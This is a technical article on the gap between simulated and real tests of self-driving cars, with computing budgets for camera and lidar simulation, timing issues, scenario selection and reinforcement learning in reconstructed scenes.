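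| Software version | Stops in time on a test track | Stops in time in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 90% |
| B | 61% | 91% |
| C | 70% | 95% |
| D | 78% | 96% |
| E | 90% | 98% |

The correlation is 0.98, and both tests rank the versions in the same order, so a developer can rely on this simulator to find out which version is better. But a developer who releases any version that stops in 95% of simulated runs would release C, D and E, which hit the dummy in 30%, 22% and 10% of real runs. Correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because it stays the same when every simulated score rises by a fixed amount or when every score's gap to 100% shrinks by the same proportion.

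The developer could correct the scores by fitting a line through the five pairs. One point in simulation would then correspond to about 4.2 points on the track, so a small error in the simulated rate would become a much larger error in the predicted track rate. The line might also no longer fit after a change to the software or the simulator.

### What 235 studies measured

The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how rarely researchers follow an error all the way to the test result. They searched for peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap since 2018 and kept 235, of which 105 concern perception. They sorted the measures into four families:

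- 107 studies compared sensor data or perception output
- 96 compared driving behaviour
- 37 compared vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering
- 34 compared safety outcomes, such as collisions.

Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one family. Nine used at least three families, and three used all four. Even these studies may not show that a flaw in the images changed the driving, or that the change in driving altered a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies established those links.

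Most of the 235 studies set out to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 compared the two directly, so the field has real data. The survey leaves out company reports such as NVIDIA's lidar validation, and companies may run fuller comparisons than researchers publish. Outsiders can't repeat most of the work because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

### One small car in four kinds of test

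A rare experiment that follows the gap from the image to the outcome used a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a virtual copy of the car and ran matching tests in four ways:

- **Software only:** the car, its sensors and the track are all virtual.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real car drives on a real floor, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
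- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its real sensors, and the simulator adds virtual obstacles to their data.
- **Real:** the car, the sensors and the obstacles are all real.

Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second, so the simulator could render each view from the car's actual position. One of the two driving systems steered directly from camera images, using a network trained on real recordings. The other detected obstacles with a short-range depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

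| Test | System | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

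The software-only simulator was too hard for the camera system in the first room and too easy in the second. It was also too easy for the depth-sensor system on the bend. No single correction to its scores would fix both kinds of error.

To trace the cause of the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the real failures had come from perception. The simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the real one under the same throttle commands. Even so, with the true obstacle positions, the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

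In the obstacle scenes, the SSIM between simulated and real camera images was 0.21 for fully rendered images and 0.93 for mixed reality. The ranking agrees with the driving results, but the size of the difference is a poor measure of rendering quality. A mixed-reality image is a real photograph with one virtual object added, so most of its pixels match regardless of how well the object is rendered.

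The experiment was also limited in scale. The car drove on two simple indoor tracks with static obstacles, and the simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, although it used high-resolution photographs of the real floors. The researchers say that these factors may have widened the gap. There were also few runs. A system with a 50% failure rate has about a 14% chance of failing two or fewer times in eight runs, so the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality results on the bend may not really differ. The experiment is good evidence that one simulator can be wrong in opposite directions, but it provides only weak evidence about how wrong a modern simulator is for a full-size car.

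### What practitioners and regulators ask for

For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who work on testing, each at a different company. The interviewees thought the fidelity a simulator needs depends on what it is used to test. A simulator that is adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. One interviewee added that it is difficult to judge how realistic images and point clouds are.

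Another practitioner described a gap that better rendering cannot close. A network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the car's computer, so a simulation that runs the development version does not test the software the car will use. The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through their own contacts and relied on what participants told them, so the study shows what some practitioners think but not how common each view is.

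Regulators now demand evidence that a simulator is fit for its use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), they must also ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

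The companion proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road testing together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft guidance document explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations.

Earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) is more detailed and calls for an assessment of what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

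Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also accepts some virtual tests. Its protocol requires the manufacturer to qualify the simulation model and verify results with physical tests, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that it allows idealised perception within the specified procedure. As with any object-level test, a good virtual result under this protocol is not evidence that the car would detect a pedestrian behind a van.

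Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn such requirements into measurable limits for each claim. They also suggest counting a test as unresolved when a plausible simulator error could reverse its result. This would be stricter than a plain pass or fail, and most useful in close cases, such as a car stopping centimetres from a child.

### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi, the truck developer behind the highway lidar study, gives its simulator, Waabi World, an average realism score of 99.7%. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that the company considers this accurate enough to prove its driverless trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads.

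BetaKit's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* explains that Waabi recreates real situations as digital twins and scores its simulator by measuring how far the truck's path in each twin departs from its path on the road. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, told Tech Brew (2025) that the same software should perform "exactly the same maneuver" in both worlds. Comparing paths rather than images is sensible because it includes the combined effect of every error in the sensors, the perception and the truck's motion.

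The size of the remaining 0.3% depends on the distance it is measured against. A truck at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.8 metres, about half a lane. Measured against the width of a lane, 0.3% would be about a centimetre. An average can also hide the worst cases. A thousand scenarios would average 99.7% if each matched 99.7%, or if 997 matched perfectly and three did not match at all.

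The choice of scenarios matters as much. On a quiet highway, a truck that holds its lane would follow nearly the same path even in a crude simulator, so the score needs to be compared with a deliberately bad simulator's score on the same scenarios. In *Drive&Gen*, the plans still matched in most scenes when the other cars were in the wrong places. BetaKit reports that recreating dangerous situations for tests is practically impossible, which leaves few paired real and simulated runs for the cases where proof of safety matters most.

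Waabi partly addresses this with mixed-reality testing, which applies the model-car method to full-size trucks. On a test track, Waabi alters the truck's live camera and lidar data so that the software responds to virtual road users as if they were there. The truck, its brakes and its delays are real, and a virtual pedestrian can step out without risk to anyone. But the simulator still generates the pedestrian's lidar points and pixels, so the test can't confirm that a real pedestrian would produce the same sensor data. The UN rules would still require a manufacturer to add conventional track and road tests.

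## The computing time of sensor simulation

When Waabi's computer draws a virtual pedestrian into a real truck's live camera images, each image has to be ready within a fraction of a second because the truck keeps moving. A purely virtual test has no such deadline, because the simulator can stop its clock until it finishes the next image. Whether a simulator is fast enough therefore depends on the test and on which kind of speed the developer measures.

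### Real-time factor, latency and throughput

The real-time factor is the simulated time divided by the computing time. A 20-second scene that takes 40 seconds to compute has a factor of 0.5, and a factor of 1 is real time. Latency is the time between requesting a frame and receiving it. Throughput is the number of frames per second that all the machines produce together.

Suppose a renderer needs one second per image, and a developer with 240 machines wants to simulate eight cameras at 30 frames a second. In an open-loop test, the camera positions are fixed in advance, so all the machines can work at once and produce 240 images a second, which is real time. In a closed-loop test, the next positions depend on how the driving software responds to the current images, so only eight machines can work at a time and the real-time factor drops to about 0.03. The developer can use the other 232 machines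 by running 30 different tests in parallel, but each test still runs 30 times slower than real time.

Splitting one simulation across several processors can shorten the delay, but each processor then produces fewer images per second. The four-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the video generator, takes 1,289 milliseconds to produce 16 frames per camera on one GB300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre processor, and 151 milliseconds on sixteen. This is 8.5 times faster with 16 times the hardware, so running a separate simulation on each of the sixteen processors would produce almost twice as many images per second as sharing one simulation among them.

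Simulation results also have to stay the same when the work is spread over many machines. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, argues in *From Procedural Generation to Determinism* (2020) that engineers can test a change to their algorithms in isolation only if parallel and single runs match.

Latency becomes critical when the simulator can't pause, as in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which feed simulated inputs to the car's real computer on schedule. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a simulator in which a person drives alongside an automated car, schedules the start of every computing cycle and measures how late the cycle begins. If the lag grows too large, it stops drawing pictures until it has caught up. A sensor simulator can't do this, because the driving software needs the pictures.

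### The budget of one car

Consider a car with eight 8-megapixel cameras at 30 frames a second and one lidar with 128 beams, which fires in 1,800 directions per turn and makes ten turns a second. The cameras need

$$8 \times 30 = 240 \text{ images per second},$$

which leaves 4.2 milliseconds per image if one machine draws them one after another. Together they contain 1.92 billion pixels. At 12 bits per raw pixel, that is 23 gigabits a second, or about 10 terabytes for each hour of driving. A game engine that outputs three colours of 8 bits each has to move twice as much.

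The lidar needs

$$128 \times 1{,}800 \times 10 \approx 2.3 \text{ million directions per second}.$$

Simulating the width of each beam with nine rays raises this to about 21 million. Real-time closed-loop driving also requires the simulator to render all eight images of one moment within 33 milliseconds. If the simulator waits for the driving software's answer before it renders the next images, those 33 milliseconds must also cover the software's computing time.

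### Where the time goes

*CARLA-Autoware-Bridge* (Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues, 2024) measured how sensors slow down CARLA, which uses rasterisation. The tests ran CARLA 0.9.15 on a workstation with an RTX 4090, a fast gaming graphics card, while the open-source software Autoware drove the car.

| Sensors | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, 1,280 × 720 pixels | 41.0 | 24 ms |
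| Three cameras, 1,280 × 720 | 23.8 | 42 ms |
| One camera, 1,920 × 1,080 | 33.2 | 30 ms |
| Two cameras, 1,920 × 1,080 | 23.9 | 42 ms |
| Three cameras, 1,920 × 1,080 | 18.2 | 55 ms |
| One lidar, 100,000 points a second | 95.7 | 10 ms |
| One lidar, 1 million points a second | 36.3 | 28 ms |
| Four lidars, 1 million points a second each | 11.2 | 89 ms |

**Resolution and the number of cameras** both increase computing time, but less than proportionally. The larger image has 2.25 times as many pixels as the smaller one but took about a quarter longer, because part of the work for each frame doesn't depend on the image. Each additional camera at the higher resolution added about 12 milliseconds. At that rate, eight cameras would take nearly 120 milliseconds per frame, and the cameras in the budget have four times as many pixels as these.

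Kaljavesi and colleagues treat 30 frames a second as the threshold for real time, but the real-time factor also depends on the length of a simulation step. With steps of a thirtieth of a second, the three large cameras run at a factor of 0.61. With steps of 0.05 seconds, CARLA's usual default, the same frame rate gives a factor of 0.91, but the software receives only 20 images per simulated second.

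Small numbers of lidar rays take little computing time. Four lidars with 100,000 points a second each ran at 50.6 frames a second, close to the 52.6 for one lidar with 500,000, so the total number of points mattered more than the number of devices. The budget's 2.3 million directions fall between the loads of two and three million-point lidars, which ran at 21.4 and 15.1 frames a second. CARLA's lidar would therefore miss the threshold even without cameras and with only one ray per beam. The run time of *Car-STAGE* (2025), a framework meant to collect CARLA data faster, grew with each added lidar almost as fast as plain CARLA's.

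The number of light paths per pixel multiplies the work again. If each path meets four surfaces, one path per pixel requires 7.7 billion searches for the next surface per simulated second, and 100 paths per pixel require 768 billion.

**Sub-steps for motion** take a lot of computing time when a simulator updates the whole world at each one. *KITTI-CARLA* (2021) ran CARLA in one-millisecond steps so that its lidar, turning ten times a second, would show the distortion of a real sweep. The lidar covered a hundredth of a turn in each step, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 centimetres. But the simulator has to take 1,000 steps per simulated second instead of 30. If each step takes 10 milliseconds to compute, one simulated second takes 10 seconds before the simulator draws any images. Renderers based on Gaussian blobs can avoid the extra steps by including the sensor's motion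 when they calculate where each blob appears.

**Copying data** adds time after the renderer has finished. In the set-up that Kaljavesi and colleagues released, with two lidars and one camera, the program that passes sensor data from CARLA to Autoware added 7.8 milliseconds on average and up to 15. The delay rose quickly with larger point clouds, probably because the program converts every point to another coordinate system. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* sends its frames as compressed JPEG images, which reduces the data but causes a loss of detail unrelated to the simulated camera.

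Writing images to disk can be slower still. *CosFly* (2026) recorded images of 1,280 × 720 pixels in CARLA 0.9.16, along with depth and object labels, at 1.07 frames a second. The graphics processor was busy only 46% of the time, so something other than rendering must have caused much of the delay. Running several copies of CARLA at once used more of the processor, which was close to its limit with more than four copies. With six, the CARLA servers restarted 16 times and one recording failed completely.

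The driving software also needs computing time, and a simulator that pauses while the software runs can hide the delay. If the software takes 120 milliseconds to decide during such a pause, the virtual car reacts faster than a real one would. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a correction for CARLA. When the software needs more than two simulation steps but less than three, the virtual car skips two decisions and repeats its last steering, throttle and braking for three steps. The test may still run slower than real time, but the delay now affects how the virtual car drives.

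### Measured speeds

*SimULi* (Turki, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures several methods of rendering reconstructed scenes on the same recordings. The SimULi method is NVIDIA's own, and it draws Gaussian blobs and supports fisheye lenses and spinning lidars. The table converts the paper's figures and others to the time a single processor would need for one simulated second of the eight cameras in the budget.

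| Method | Measurement | Million pixels per second | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterisation | CARLA, three cameras, RTX 4090 (Kaljavesi and colleagues) | 113 | 17 seconds |
| Path tracing | ISET, more than an hour per image (Chen and colleagues) | – | more than 10 days |
| Radiance field | NeuRAD, A100 (Turki and colleagues) | 11 | 2.8 minutes |
| Gaussian splatting | SplatAD, A100 (Turki and colleagues) | 89 | 22 seconds |
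| Gaussian splatting | SimULi, A100 (Turki and colleagues) | 136 | 14 seconds |
| Video generator | One camera, GB300 (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*) | 61 | 31 seconds |

These conversions are rough. The measurements used images of about 1 or 2 megapixels and different hardware (the A100 is a data-centre processor from 2020), and the CARLA figure includes Autoware's load. On larger images, a game engine or a splatting renderer would probably take less time per pixel, because some of its work doesn't grow with resolution. A video generator would probably take more, because its network compares parts of the image with one another. ISET simulates full spectra and a detailed lens, so it is an extreme example of path tracing. A renderer that uses three colours and few paths would be far faster.

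The table shows that the label "real-time" alone gives little information about a simulator's speed. *SimULi* describes its method as real-time, and its 136 million pixels a second are enough for two cameras of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 30 frames a second. *AETHER*, which compares closed-loop simulators, classes CARLA, HUGSIM and itself as real-time and UniSim as too slow, without specifying a number of cameras. Fourteen A100 processors running SimULi would have enough throughput for the eight cameras in the budget. However, a single processor would take 59 milliseconds to render each image, almost twice the time between frames, so several processors would have to share every image.

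SimULi traces 11 million lidar directions a second, enough for almost five of the budget's lidars, while SplatAD traces 1.2 million and NeuRAD 1.1 million. Part of the gain comes from giving the lidar its own, smaller set of blobs. This also improved the accuracy of both simulated sensors, because small calibration errors between them no longer force a compromise in fitting a shared set. But two sets of blobs can place the same surface in different positions. Turki and colleagues limit this by pulling the camera's blobs towards the lidar's during fitting.

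Reconstructions also take computing time to fit, which rendering speeds don't include. NuRec takes 75 minutes to fit a 20-second scene, which is 225 seconds of computing per simulated second if the developer uses the scene once, and less than a quarter of a second if the developer uses it for 1,000 tests.

Video generators have sped up the most. Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowSim* that DreamForge, a video generator from 2024, took 92 seconds on an A100 to reach a point half a second ahead. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* produces 0.27 seconds of video from one camera in 118 milliseconds. The denoising network takes 84 milliseconds of that time, encoding the line drawings takes 28 and the decoder takes 6.

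The model's speed comes from several compromises. It removes noise in two steps instead of many, keeps only about a second of past video, and fixes the path for several frames at once. It also uses the faster decoder, which lowered the detection scores, so no single version achieved both the published speed and the best published quality.

### Learned denoising, upscaling and repair

A renderer can save time by computing fewer pixels and using a neural network to fill in the rest. Rendering at half the width and height, for example, cuts the number of pixels by three quarters. If a strip of a pedestrian's shoulder 5 pixels wide shows past a van at full resolution, the renderer computes only two or three pixels across it, and the network has to estimate where the edge lies.

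Turki and colleagues report that UniSim and NeuRAD, which enlarge their images with a network, produce blur and wrong lettering. They also report that SplatAD, which uses a network for colours that change with the viewing angle, garbled the writing on a sign. A car that reads speed limits could misread such a sign in simulation but not on the road. However, they are judging competitors to their own method, SimULi, and the scores are less one-sided. On real images from held-out positions, SimULi did slightly better on the pixel-based measure PSNR (27.1 against SplatAD's 26.7, where higher is better), but SplatAD did better on the feature-based measure LPIPS (0.193 against 0.220, where lower is better).

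Denoising can also remove a real signal. For example, the oncoming headlight reflected in a wet road fills about one part in 56,000 of the possible directions. If its reflection covers 2,000 pixels and the renderer follows one path per pixel in a random direction, no path reaches the lamp in about 96% of frames, and the denoiser receives a road without glare. In the other frames, it receives one or two very bright dots that look just like noise. Aiming paths at known lamps solves this problem, but not when the lamp's light reaches the road by reflecting off a shiny van.

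Networks that repair images of reconstructed scenes also give mixed results. *AETHER* trains one on pairs of a real photograph and a flawed rendering from an unfinished reconstruction. The network then cleans up every simulated image in a single step. On the recorded path, it improved the images' FID from 47.2 to 16.9 (lower is better). But the detection score of UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, rose only from 0.263 to 0.265, compared with 0.380 on real images. VAD, a second driving network, benefited much more. Its score rose from 0.107 to 0.170, compared with 0.202 on real images. In closed loop, VAD completed 42% of its route with the repair network and 10% without it.

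The choice of repair network also affects detection. UniAD kept at least 94% of its detection score up to 3 metres from the recorded path with AETHER's own repair network. With Difix, an existing network used as published, the score fell to 69% at only 0.5 to 1 metre from the path.

AETHER also checked whether the repair moved objects, because the lidar data come from the unrepaired scene. Road users shifted by a median of 0.05 pixels, and a detector found 15% more of them after the repair. The small shift is good evidence that cameras and lidar still agree about position, but it can't show whether a sharpened pedestrian looks as faint or clear as in a real camera image.

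### Simulators that skip the sensors

FlowSim skips rendering images. An end-to-end driving network normally turns camera images into an internal representation, a large set of numbers that its later parts use to detect objects and plan. FlowSim predicts the next representation from an earlier one, together with the list of surrounding objects, the map and the car's own movement. The later parts of the network then plan from this prediction as they would from real images. One step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds on an A100, compared with 0.13 seconds for SplatAD, and it also saves the time the driving network would have spent processing images.

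Wu and colleagues tested how closely UniAD's output on simulated data matched its output on real data. Half a second ahead, the planned path deviated by an average of 0.53 metres with FlowSim and 0.31 with SplatAD, though SplatAD could use real earlier images. In the test four seconds ahead, SplatAD had to rely on its own earlier images, and the deviations were 0.66 metres for FlowSim and 0.61 for SplatAD. FlowSim was better on the positions of detected objects, which were off by 2.2 metres on average, against 4.7 for SplatAD. Wu and colleagues describe FlowSim as competitive with image-based simulation and often better. This is true for object positions, but for planning, the output that moves the car, the two were almost level at 1.5 and 2.5 seconds ahead, and SplatAD did better at half a second and at four seconds.

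The simplified input that makes FlowSim fast also prevents it from revealing new perception failures. The input lists a pedestrian's position but not a black coat or the glare behind it, so FlowSim can only reproduce how the network usually responds to a pedestrian in that position. It also has to learn from examples which of the listed pedestrians are hidden behind a van. Like a perception error model, it has to be fitted again for each new driving network. The comparisons with real data used recorded movements, and Wu and colleagues show only an illustrative example in closed loop.

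Object-level simulators are faster by several orders of magnitude. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, report more than a million steps per second on a single graphics processor, including consumer models. They count one step for every road user that the program moves:

$$\text{agent steps per second} = \frac{S \times \sum_{k=1}^{N} |A_k|}{\Delta T},$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $|A_k|$ the number of road users in virtual world $k$, $N$ the number of worlds and $\Delta T$ the computing time. A million could mean 500 worlds with 40 road users each, advancing 50 steps a second. If each step covers a tenth of a second, every single world then runs at only five times real time. The enormous figure is a throughput, and it can't be set beside the frame rate of a camera simulator.

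GPUDrive reaches its speed by leaving out almost everything a camera would record. It represents roads as chains of points and cuts the number of points by a factor of 10 to 15, which makes curves slightly less accurate. The simulator is so fast that learning takes up most of the training time. Training driving agents processes about 30 million steps an hour, or 8,300 a second, which is less than 1% of the simulator's maximum speed.

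GPUDrive offers a simple lidar, which casts rays to determine what each road user can see. It doesn't need to model materials, return strengths or ray drop, but it treats every object as a box of the same height. A real roof-mounted lidar can detect a child's head over the bonnet of a parked car, but in GPUDrive the parked car's box hides the child until the child steps out past its end.

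## How simulator speed limits training and testing

Tests with real hardware, such as a car's own computer or a truck on a test track, need every simulated frame on time. For all other uses, slow rendering only reduces how much a developer can train or test in a day.

| Use | Deadline for each frame | What a slow renderer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training perception | None | Fewer examples a day |
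| Open-loop test in software | None | A later result |
| Closed-loop test in software | None | Fewer tests a day |
| Learning by trial and error in simulation | None | Fewer attempts to learn from |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Yes | Late frames, which can spoil the test |
| Mixed-reality test with a real vehicle | Yes | Virtual road users in the wrong place |

### Feeding the car's real computer

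In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the computer that will go into the car sits on a bench, and the simulator replaces the rest of the car. An adapter sends the computer simulated raw camera values over the same kind of cable, in the same format and at the same rate as the real cameras would. These values have to include the colour mosaic and the noise, because the computer's image signal processor works on raw values. Lidars usually send their points in many small packets, so the simulator has to spread each sweep over the full tenth of a second that the sweep takes. The computer sends back steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the virtual car.

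Some test benches skip the cable and pass finished images straight to the perception software. This needs less equipment, but it leaves the camera inputs and the image signal processor untested.

At 30 frames a second, the simulator must deliver an image every 33 milliseconds. If one takes 45 milliseconds, the driving software may reuse the previous image, continue without one, or report a broken camera and slow the car down, depending on its design. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a skipped frame means the car drives another metre on old information. If the lidar data arrive on time and the image doesn't, the two sensors also place the same pedestrian at different distances. Engineers could then spend days looking for a fault in the car when the renderer caused the problem. They can avoid this by logging each frame's arrival time and discarding runs with missed deadlines.

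A constant delay is easier to handle than an irregular one because the simulator can compensate for it. If each image always takes 60 milliseconds to produce and several processors overlap their work, the images still arrive at the right rate, but each one shows the street from 60 milliseconds ago. The simulator can correct this by predicting the car's position 60 milliseconds ahead and rendering from there. Even if the car starts braking at 7 metres per second squared in that interval, the prediction is wrong by only about 1.3 centimetres. This correction does not work for irregular delays.

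In a closed-loop bench test, the simulator must render each image while the test runs, because the image depends on the car's last command. Rendering speed doesn't limit an open-loop test on the same bench, because the developer can render the whole sequence beforehand and play it back on schedule.

### The reaction delay that a paused clock hides

A software-only test usually stops the clock while the driving software computes, so the virtual car reacts instantly.

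Suppose the software needs 100 milliseconds to turn an image into a braking command. A real car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time, then needs another 64.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the software first detects a stationary lorry 66 metres ahead, the real car starts braking 63 metres away and hits the lorry at about 9.5 mph. In a simulator that pauses while the software computes, the virtual car starts braking at 66 metres and stops with 1.7 metres to spare.

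The hidden delay is much longer for the largest driving models. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, timed two of them on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 took 940 milliseconds per plan and Qwen-Drive 1.0 took 1,181, or 28 and 35 metres of motorway driving. AlpaSim nevertheless gave both a new decision every 100 simulated milliseconds. Alpamayo's score of 55.2% there therefore describes a car that reacts far faster than this hardware allows. (AlpaSim's scene score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the recorded route. Otherwise it rises with progress, up to 100% for covering 80% of the route.)

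To model the delay, a simulator can hold each command back, as the CARLA correction for slow software does. If an image dates from step $k$, the software needs a time $d$, and each simulation step lasts $\Delta t$, the command takes effect at step

$$k + \left\lceil \frac{d}{\Delta t} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 10-millisecond steps, a 100-millisecond delay postpones the command by ten steps.

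The value of $d$ should be measured on the car's own computer and vary between decisions as it does there. If one decision in a hundred takes 300 milliseconds, the car occasionally travels 9 metres before it reacts, and an average would hide this. *Lao Siji* reports a median of 42 milliseconds per frame, within its 100-millisecond step, but the test ran on a desktop graphics card, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest frames took.

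Measured delays also cover only the conditions tested, so they may miss slowdowns that occur when a computer overheats or another program competes for its processor. Song and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said that software simulation may be enough for some functions, but that exposing hardware failures and delays requires tests with real hardware.

### Why repeated runs differ

Some simulators keep the clock running while the driving software computes. The software then receives whichever image is ready, which depends on how busy the machine is. If a background task delays one image, the car brakes a frame later and ends up in a slightly different position. It then receives different images, and the difference can grow until one run ends in a collision and the next doesn't.

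*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated CARLA runs with the same starting conditions varied significantly. It identified machine load and collisions between road users as key causes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA still behaves differently given the same input. It adds that the simulator doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene, so traffic can differ between runs with no record of the difference.

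Using fixed time steps and making the simulator and the software wait for each other removes much of this variation, but some can remain. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and programs running at the same time as other sources.

Results from AlpaSim suggest that the remaining variation between runs can be small. Da Col and colleagues ran unmodified driving models three times each on 441 scenes. Two models that always give the same plan for the same input scored 26.5% and 3.9%, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points. Alpamayo 1.5 had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, probably because it generates its plans partly at random.

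The average result over hundreds of scenes can be stable while single scenes flip between passing and failing from run to run. If a fault appears in 20% of the runs of one scenario, there is a 33% chance that it won't appear in five runs. A developer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes 14 times as much simulation as running the scenario once.

### A hundred million kilometres

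Driving 100 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h takes 2 million hours. A thousand machines running at a real-time factor of 1 would finish in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. At a factor of 0.1, they would need more than two years. With SimULi's splatting renderer, which takes about 14 seconds per simulated second for eight large cameras, they would need more than three years, not counting the time to run the driving software.

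Unnamed industry analysts estimate that Baidu's Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day with generated camera and lidar data, according to *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At 50 km/h, this is equivalent to about 83 simulations running in real time around the clock. At 100,000 kilometres a day, 100 million kilometres would take 1,000 days. The estimate is of capacity, so Baidu may actually run less.

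Running tests in parallel works well because most tests don't depend on each other. A developer can cut the 2 million hours into 360 million clips of 20 seconds and spread them across any number of machines. Each test still takes as long as before, which matters when a test needs a long drive to reveal errors that build up slowly.

**Choosing informative scenarios** saves far more. Most kilometres are uneventful, and a developer can estimate the collision rate without simulating them:

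$$\text{collisions per km} = \sum_s f_s\, p_s,$$

where $f_s$ is how often a type of scenario occurs per kilometre and $p_s$ is the probability that the car then causes a collision. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 kilometres, random driving over 100 million kilometres would include about 1,000 such events. Simulating only those events, at 20 seconds each, takes less than six hours on one machine in real time. A thousand machine-hours would cover 180,000 variations.

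The saving depends on knowing $f_s$. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the developer assumed, the true risk from them is twice the estimate. A type of scenario that nobody thought of is left out of the sum, even though it may cause a crash. Ordinary random driving can still help find such gaps.

The same selection helps with training. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted recorded drives into 240 combinations of speed changes, turning and nearby road users, and looked for those that were rare in their training data. They also searched for clips that resembled the model's failures. In total they kept 1,400 of about 10,000 clips.

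**Running a faster simulator first** limits rendering to the scenarios that need it. *SimFusion* (2026) applies this idea, known as multi-fidelity simulation, to testing driving systems. If an object-level simulator runs a million scenarios and the car comes within a metre of another road user in 20,000 of them, rendering only those cuts the rendering by a factor of 50.

An object-level simulator doesn't test perception, so it may count a pedestrian in a black coat on a dark road as an easy case. The developer should also render scenarios likely to be hard for perception, such as night scenes and half-hidden pedestrians, along with a random sample of the apparently easy ones. A 1% sample would add about 9,800 scenarios here, and any failures in it would show how much the object-level test misses.

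### Learning by trial and error

Driving networks mostly learn by imitating recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, the software instead drives, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its network to make choices with better results more likely. In an example from NVIDIA's tutorial for AlpaGym, which connects this kind of training to AlpaSim, progress adds 1 point, a collision subtracts 10 and leaving the road subtracts 5.

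Rewards arrive late. A collision 12 seconds into a drive may result from a steering decision at 9 seconds, and one run can't show which of the many decisions in between was at fault. The program therefore credits each decision at time $t$ with the discounted sum of later rewards,

$$G_t = \sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k},$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision three seconds later counts at 74% of its full cost. Good decisions stand out only after many runs with slightly different choices. The usual algorithms also learn mainly from recent runs, because older ones show how an outdated version of the network behaved. The simulator must keep rendering new images throughout training.

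In an experiment without images by Da Col and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million runs of 9 seconds to reach 95% of the target score. In AlpaSim, their eight H100s took 524 seconds to simulate 32 scenes of 20 seconds, including the time to run the driving model. At that speed, the 6.2 million runs would take about 530 days. A network that learns from images might need more runs or fewer, but the estimate shows why few developers attempt such training directly.

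Rendering is not always the part of a simulation step that takes the most time. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time per AlpaSim step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds by speeding up a large driving model. Rendering is only part of the remaining 463 milliseconds, so it took at most about 40% of the original time, and a faster renderer alone would have saved less.

### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

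*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first project to train an end-to-end driving network by having it practise in scenes made of Gaussian blobs. The team chose 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and reconstructed each one. The network first learned by imitation, then practised in 3,968 of the scenes. Each action it chose covered half a second, which reduced the number of decisions per run. A run ended as soon as the car hit something or strayed too far from the human's path, because the images become unreliable after that.

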